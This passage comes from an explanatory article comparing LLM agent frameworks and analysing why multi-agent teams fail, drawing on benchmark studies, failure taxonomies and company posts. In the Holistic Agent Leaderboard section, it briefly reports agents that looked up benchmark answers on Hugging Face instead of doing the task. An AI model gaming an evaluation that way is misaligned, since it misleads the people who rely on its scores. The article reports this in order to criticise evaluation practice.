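This gap is slightly larger than the gain from replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4. It fits the criticism that ReAct's performance in ALFWorld depends heavily on how closely the examples resemble the task.

Another of AutoGen's improvements did not need a solved example of the user's exact task. At the start, and whenever the model chose the same action three times in a row, the software reminded it of basic facts about the game, such as that it must pick up an object before examining it. Success rose from 54% to 69%. AutoGPT could have used a similar check, although the reminders came from studying failures in this particular game.

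On GAIA, the framework again had the larger effect. In Hu and colleagues' results for CAMEL, GPT-4o gained 17 points when a role-playing pair replaced a single agent. Replacing the models in Workforce with Claude 3.7 Sonnet added 9 points. However, the models in that swap were much closer in ability than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The relative effects of framework and model therefore depend on which ones are compared, so a single percentage for each would mean little.

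### Newer models and larger comparisons

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, built software for running such comparisons on a large scale. They tested nine models on nine benchmarks in 21,730 runs, which cost about $40,000. They found that the software around a model, which they call a scaffold, has a large effect on both accuracy and cost.

Kapoor and colleagues also found that earlier results were hard to compare, because researchers had tested four or more of these models with the same scaffold on only two of the nine benchmarks. On some benchmarks, they ran both a specialized agent and a general-purpose one, but their scaffolds did not include any of the five frameworks described here.

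More expensive models did not always score much higher. On ScienceAgentBench, a test of data analysis, GPT-5 scored 30%, while the smaller o4-mini scored 27% at about a fifth of the cost. Letting a model reason more lowered its accuracy in most runs.

Kapoor and colleagues also used a language model to help them read agents' logs, and found reasons to distrust some high scores. Some agents searched for the benchmark on the website Hugging Face and looked up the answer instead of doing the task. One scaffold had leaked information about the test, so its results had to be thrown out. Neither problem shows up in an accuracy figure. The first could also affect Rasheed and colleagues' comparison, because it gave agents a web search tool and used benchmarks whose answers are public.

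The length of the tasks that models can complete has grown quickly since these frameworks appeared. The evaluation group METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025, METR reported that the best model's horizon was about an hour on its tasks, most of which involve software, and that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Models released since that report can complete much longer tasks.

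Frameworks probably account for only a small part of this growth, because the basic loop of action and result has changed little since ReAct. The loop is still necessary, because a model can't complete a day's programming work without software that runs its commands and returns the results.

A newer model changes which faults in a framework matter most. GPT-3.5 needed help to detect that it had not finished a household task, and a current model needs much less of that help. But in a longer run, the software has more time to build up an oversized record or repeat a failed call, as CAMEL and Upsonic did with a recent model on questions that take a person a minute or two.

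### The test that is still missing

Nobody has tested all five original designs with the same current model. Such a test would use the spring 2023 version of AutoGPT, Nakajima's 140-line BabyAGI script, CAMEL's two role-playing agents, a sequential CrewAI crew and a LangGraph workflow. Every design would get the same tools and token budget. The tasks would need to have answers that a program can check and be long enough for planning and delegation to matter.

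Two baselines would also be necessary. One is the model answering on its own, which would show whether any of the frameworks helped. The other is a plain agent loop with no task list, roles or graph, which would show whether adding these was worthwhile. Running the whole set with GPT-4 as well would show which designs compensated for weaknesses in older models that newer models no longer have.

Even then, Nakajima's script would be hard to compare fairly because it had no tools. Adding them would change the design, and leaving them out would guarantee failure on any task that needs current facts. CrewAI and LangGraph would also be hard to compare because a developer has to write the roles in CrewAI and the graph in LangGraph. Their scores would depend heavily on that developer's skill, and the scores of two developers using LangGraph could differ more than those of AutoGPT and BabyAGI.

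## Why do teams of agents still fail when they have roles and loops?

Roles assign each agent a job and loops let it try again, but neither gives the agent a way to know what the others have decided or whether the combined result is right. Teams do well on tasks that split into independent parts, while a single agent usually does better when each step depends on the one before.

### What goes wrong in practice

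*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 1,642 run records from seven multi-agent systems. None of the seven systems is a framework described here, but one, ChatDev, works much like CAMEL. Its agents work in pairs to discuss a program's design, write the code and then test it, with one agent giving instructions and the other carrying them out.

Six experts began by reading about 150 records without a fixed list of failures and grouping the problems they found. Three of them then labeled small batches of the same records separately, compared their labels and refined the definitions. They measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

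κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of labels on which two people agree, and pₑ is the share expected by chance. The experts reached a kappa of 0.88, which would mean they agreed on 94% of labels if chance alone produced 50% agreement.

That figure is for people who had already discussed the definitions together. Cemri and colleagues used OpenAI's o1 model to label records in bulk, and its agreement with the experts was lower, at 0.77. The final list has 14 kinds of failure in three classes.

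| Class | Share of failures | Most common kinds |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating steps (15.7%); not recognizing when to stop (12.4%); disobeying the task's requirements (11.8%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Acting against their own reasoning (13.2%); drifting off task (7.4%); not asking for clarification (6.8%) |
| Checking the result | 23.5% | Incorrect checks (9.1%); missing or incomplete checks (8.2%); stopping too early (6.2%) |

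A smaller set of 210 records gave similar shares of 41.8%, 36.9% and 21.3%.

Many of these failures can also happen with a single agent. AutoGPT repeated steps, misjudged when to stop and, in the marathon run, planned to read a web page but requested another search. These three kinds of failure make up 41.3% of those in the table. If a model already has these faults, using it to run more agents creates more opportunities for them to occur.

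Other failures do come from the division of work. In one run, an agent in charge of a phone app had the information that the login username had to be a phone number. It didn't pass this on to the supervisor, which kept trying to log in with the wrong username and never asked what was wrong. The agents had suitable roles and could try again, but they didn't share the information needed to log in.

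Having a tester on the team did not guarantee a useful test. ChatDev's agents reviewed a chess program and confirmed that it compiled, but did not check that it followed the rules of chess.

Cemri and colleagues tried two kinds of repair on ChatDev and AG2, a successor to AutoGen: clearer prompts and changes to the structure. For the structural changes, they gave ChatDev a loop that ended only when its chief technology officer agent confirmed that the program satisfied every review, or when the loop reached a limit. In AG2, they used separate agents for solving, coding and checking.

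| System and test | Original | Clearer prompts | New structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatDev, small programs | 25.0% | 34.4% | 40.6% |
| ChatDev, HumanEval | 89.6% | 90.3% | 91.5% |
| AG2 with GPT-4, math | 84.75% | 89.75% | 85.50% |
| AG2 with GPT-4o, math | 84.25% | 89.00% | 88.83% |

The loop helped ChatDev most on the small programs, but ChatDev still failed on nearly 60% of them. In AG2, rewriting the prompts worked at least as well as adding a dedicated checker and was cheaper.

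The taxonomy leaves out some failures because it is based on records of conversations and tool calls. *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 3* (2026) points out that the best-known systems of 2023 had no protection against two agents overwriting each other's work in the same file. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) searched 600 of Cemri and colleagues' records for one such timing fault and found no cases, but a fault in the timing of access to shared data would not necessarily appear in those records.

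Agents that belong to different people or companies have further problems because each keeps private records. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), such an agent may never discover that another has an ability it needs, or may delegate a job and then fail to use the answer.

### One agent against several

Cemri and colleagues' records show how teams fail, but not whether a single agent would have done better. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested this directly. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

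- **Independent:** the agents work separately, and the software joins their outputs without comparing them.
- **Centralized:** an orchestrator assigns the work, checks it and combines the results, like CrewAI's manager or a LangGraph supervisor.
- **Decentralized:** all the agents exchange messages over several rounds of debate and try to reach agreement.
- **Hybrid:** an orchestrator directs the agents, which can also message one another.

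After a 2026 update, the study covered 260 combinations of model, team structure and benchmark. The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the most capable were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Kim and colleagues gave every arrangement the same prompts, tools and total number of reasoning rounds, so a single agent got more rounds than each member of a team.

The paper describes the budgets as equal, at an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial, but the teams seem to have used more tokens overall. Centralized teams succeeded almost as often as single agents (46.3% against 46.6%) but had less than a third as many successes per token, so they must have used about three times as many tokens. The budget probably did not count all the messages between agents, in which case the comparison favored the teams.

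The table shows average scores. Percentages in parentheses are changes relative to the single agent.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | Centralized, 63.1% (+81%) | Independent (+57%) |
| Web research | 31.8% | Decentralized, 34.7% (+9%) | Independent (−35%) |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | Decentralized, 66.4% (+6%) | Independent (−11%) |
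| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | Independent, 35.0% (+2%) | Centralized, 27.8% (−19%) |
| Software repair | 52.2% | Hybrid, 51.1% (−2%) | Independent, 44.4% (−15%) |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | Hybrid, 34.6% (−39%) | Independent, 17.0% (−70%) |

Only the financial analysis benchmark shows a large gain. The differences on software repair and command-line tasks are especially uncertain because Kim and colleagues used only 20 of each.

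They also propose a rule of thumb that adding agents tends to hurt performance once a single agent succeeds more than 45% of the time. This is reasonable, since a strong agent leaves little room for improvement and coordination still adds overhead. But a decentralized team improved on a single agent's 62.9% in office tasks, and the statistical evidence is weaker than the paper's conclusion suggests, so the 45% figure is best treated as a rough guide. In the paper's strictest tests, single-agent scores still predicted scores in general, but the separate term for whether extra agents help less when the single agent is strong was not supported.

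### Why independent parts suit a team

The results differ between finance and Minecraft because of how the tasks divide. In one finance example, agents assessed a merger by splitting up the research. One read news and regulatory coverage, another searched company filings and a third studied the effect on operations. None of them needed the others' findings to begin, and the orchestrator could combine three short reports at the end. A single agent did the same searches in sequence and covered less material.

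One task in the Minecraft benchmark was to craft a diorite wall. A single agent needed three steps: look up the recipe, put six blocks of diorite in the crafting grid and craft the wall. A centralized team assigned one agent to the recipe, another to the inventory and a third to the crafting. The recipe took one lookup and everyone could already see the inventory, so the first two agents only produced reports for the others to read.

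A fixed token budget makes this worse. Suppose three agents split 4,800 tokens evenly, so that each has 1,600, and messages between them use no tokens. The team can finish a job that consists of three separate 1,500-token analyses, but no agent has enough tokens for a single 3,000-token chain of reasoning, which one agent with the whole budget could complete.

In a crafting task, the team could divide the chain, but each agent would then have to tell the next which materials remain, where they are and which steps have already failed. The single agent has all of this in its own history. An omission that would do little harm in a merger report can make the next crafting step impossible.

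Web research falls between the two. Several agents can search at once, but what one finds may change what the others should look for. This may explain why agents that exchanged findings did slightly better than a single agent, while agents that worked in isolation did much worse.

### How errors spread

Kim and colleagues also estimated how much extra work errors caused as they passed through a team. With a single agent set at 1, the figure was 17.2 for independent teams, 7.8 for decentralized, 5.1 for hybrid and 4.4 for centralized.

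Kim and colleagues derived these figures from the tokens in run records, so the figure of 17 for independent teams does not mean 17 times as many wrong answers. By their own count of failed tasks, the teams' error rates were only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's. The estimates also did not predict success once the analysis accounted for other features of the teams.

The ranking still makes sense, because agents in an independent team can't see each other's mistakes before the software joins their outputs, while an orchestrator can notice that two reports conflict or that one has left something out. Single agents omitted a necessary fact in 15.8% to 25.2% of cases, compared with 8.3% for centralized teams. But more contact between agents also creates new faults, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, which occurred in 1.8% of cases in centralized teams and 12.4% in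 hybrid ones.

Larger teams also spend more of their effort on coordination. A single agent took an average of 7.2 turns per task. For a team of n agents, Kim and colleagues fitted this formula:

turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

The fitted formula predicts 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten, although the fit used teams of at most four. Because the exponent is greater than 1, doubling the team more than doubles the number of turns.

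*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that total token use rose as teams building a web application grew, although tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents. A company pays for the total, so the low figure per agent is no reason to use eight agents if three can do the job.

### Two companies, two conclusions

In June 2025, two companies published apparently opposite advice within days of each other. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* explained how a lead agent in its Claude chatbot plans a search and sends subagents to investigate different parts at the same time. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, titled its post "Don't Build Multi-Agents".

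A team of Claude Sonnet 4 subagents led by Claude Opus 4 scored 90.2% higher than Claude Opus 4 alone on Anthropic's internal research test. One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team divided up the companies and found the answer, while the single agent ran its searches one at a time and failed. Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who had been skeptical of multi-agent systems, wrote that Anthropic's post about the system had convinced him.

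Anthropic's single agents used about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and its teams about 15 times as many, so a team used nearly four times as many as one agent. Anthropic considered this extra token use the main reason the design worked. On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. The 90.2% gain therefore shows that a team can be a good way to use more tokens, but not that it would beat one agent using the same number.

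Anthropic's early versions also had trouble with delegation. The lead agent once gave subagents a short instruction to research the computer chip shortage. One researched the car industry's 2021 chip shortage, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic found that each subagent needed an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and clear limits on its task, none of which a role such as "researcher" supplies.

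Cognition co-founder Walden Yan's argument concerned agents that build something together. His main example, summarized in *Cognition / Devin*, is a copy of the mobile game Flappy Bird. The agent assigned the background misunderstands its job and produces scenery in the style of Super Mario Bros. A second agent makes a bird that doesn't look or move like the original. A third then has to combine two parts that don't fit together.

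*Context Engineering* (2025) reprints two principles that Yan drew from this. The first is that agents should share their full histories as well as individual messages. The second is that "actions carry implicit decisions", and conflicting decisions lead to bad results. An agent that draws a bird also chooses its size, its colors and how it moves, even if nobody mentioned those choices. A later interview, *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), explains Yan's argument with a game of telephone, in which information disappears as agents pass it along.

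Sharing the history up to that point does not fully solve this. If both agents start at the same time, neither history contains the decisions the other is about to make. Yan therefore recommended a single agent working in sequence, with a model to compress the history when it grew too long. In Cognition's view, working in sequence kept decisions consistent, though critics had called AutoGPT's linear execution a weakness.

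The two arguments fit different jobs. A list of board members can come from many separate searches, and a mistake about one company doesn't affect the others, but the parts of a program have to work together. According to Plushcap's *How and when to build multi-agent systems*, LangChain similarly distinguished reading tasks, which agents can easily do in parallel, from writing tasks, which they can't. Anthropic also considered most coding a poorer fit for teams than research, so the companies disagreed less than the titles of their articles suggest.

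Anthropic's advice on tools is hard to reconcile with the findings of Kim and colleagues. In a passage quoted in *Evaluating the hype insights on multi agent system*, Anthropic recommends teams for work with many complex tools, but Kim and colleagues found that such work suffered most from coordination overhead. Budget may explain the difference, since Anthropic let its teams spend more. Kim and colleagues' evidence is also mixed, because one kind of team did slightly better on the office benchmark, which had the most tools (16).

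Cognition changed its position in April 2026, when it announced that it had added a few multi-agent processes to Devin. It now says that "a narrower class works", in which several agents contribute ideas or criticism while the writing stays "single-threaded", meaning that only one agent changes the program.

One of these processes, Cognition's automatic code review, finds an average of two bugs in each proposed change, 58% of them severe, according to ZenML's *Multi-agent systems in production code generation and review at scale*. Cognition's manager agents also direct other agents through week-long jobs. These are the company's figures for its own product, and the bug count does not show how many bugs the review missed. ZenML adds that training models to communicate and delegate well remains a problem.

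### Two coding agents on the same program

Cognition based its original argument on experience and an example. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested the same concern on 652 programming tasks, each of which involved adding two features to an existing open-source program. In the paired version, two agents received one feature each, while in the solo version a single agent received both.

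The features were compatible, and the researchers had written a joint solution to prove it. But the features affected overlapping parts of the program, so the agents had to coordinate. For instance, one agent might make stored images editable while the other added backups to the same storage process.

The two agents worked on separate copies of the program and could send each other messages at any time. At the end, the software merged their changes and ran the tests for both features. A small model cleaned up trivial conflicts, such as differences in indentation, so the agents did not fail because of them.

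Pairs of agents running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 25% of the time, about half as often as one agent doing both jobs. The gap was widest on tasks of medium difficulty. Each agent could take 100 actions, and raising that limit didn't help, so a shortage of steps does not explain the gap.

Messages between the agents reduced the number of conflicts when the software merged their changes, but did not raise the success rate. Two agents can agree on who edits which lines and still write code that doesn't work together. Khatua and colleagues found three main problems:

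- Messages were vague, wrong or too late to affect a decision, and agents sometimes ignored direct questions.
- Agents broke promises, for example by not connecting their code at the place they had agreed on.
- Agents had mistaken beliefs about their partner's plans, and sometimes overwrote the partner's changes in the belief that the two versions would merge cleanly.

Some pairs divided the work sensibly or negotiated a solution, but rarely. The experiment measures how well models coordinate on their own, without a manager, a shared workspace or joint tests during the run, all of which a developer could add. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were the strongest models in both this experiment and Kim and colleagues' study, and newer models may coordinate better.

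### Dollars or cents?

Two agents can each make a reasonable decision and together produce a broken program. For example, Agent A and Agent B are building an online shop. Agent A writes the code that stores prices, and Agent B writes the checkout, which adds $5.00 for shipping.

Agent A stores prices in whole cents, a common way to avoid rounding errors. Agent B works in dollars because the shipping fee is in dollars. Each tests its own code and gets the correct result. Agent A saves a price of $19.99 and gets back 1999, while Agent B enters a price of 19.99 and gets a total of 24.99.

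The two parts are in different files, so they merge without a conflict. The checkout then reads 1999 as dollars and charges the customer $2,004.00.

Better role prompts would not have prevented this failure, since both agents did their jobs. Giving each agent a loop would not have helped either, because both had passed their own tests and nothing would have triggered a retry.

Shared state helps only if it contains a decision before another agent needs it. If agents A and B run in the same LangGraph round, agent B can't see what agent A has just chosen. If agent A runs first and records that prices are in cents, rather than storing only the number 1999, agent B can read this before starting. The note takes only a few tokens, but the agents no longer work in parallel.

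A developer could also create one field for the unit and have both agents fill it in. If both wrote to it in the same round, LangGraph would stop the run with an error for conflicting updates. This is an easy check to add, but a developer would create the field only if they had already thought of the unit as a possible source of conflict.

**A manager** could tell both agents at the start to use cents. As with CrewAI's manager, this takes extra model calls, at least three for two workers. A manager that hadn't specified the unit could still catch the problem by reading both files afterwards, but only if it noticed that "price" means something different in each. If it read only the agents' reports, it would miss the problem, because they would say that all the tests had passed.

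**An integration test** runs the parts together. It saves a product at $19.99, sends it through the checkout and checks that the total is $24.99. The result of $2,004.00 fails the test even if nobody had thought about units. Running the test takes no model calls, but a person or agent has to write it, and the expected total must be what the customer should pay. The test also runs only after both agents have finished.

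Suppose each part takes 10 minutes to write, choosing the unit takes one minute and fixing a mismatch takes two. The options then compare like this:

| Arrangement | Does it catch the mismatch? | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Shared state, both agents at once | No, unless both fill in a field for the unit | 10 |
| Shared state, agent A before agent B | Yes, if agent A records the unit | 20 |
| Manager chooses the unit first | Yes, if the manager thinks of it | 11 |
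| Integration test at the end | Yes, if it checks the final price | 12, plus writing the test |
| One agent writes both parts | Probably, since its own choice is in its history | 20 |

For this job, the test is the most reliable safeguard, and the manager is the fastest if it identifies the problem in advance. Settling choices such as the unit early is more valuable in a larger program, where a late fix could take much longer than two minutes because other code might already depend on the wrong unit.

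A failed test also doesn't determine which agent should fix the error. If the software sends the failure to both, agent A may start storing prices in dollars while agent B starts dividing every price by 100. The checkout would then charge $5.20, and the test would fail again. Cognition's rule that only one agent writes would prevent this second mistake, since the same agent would make both decisions.
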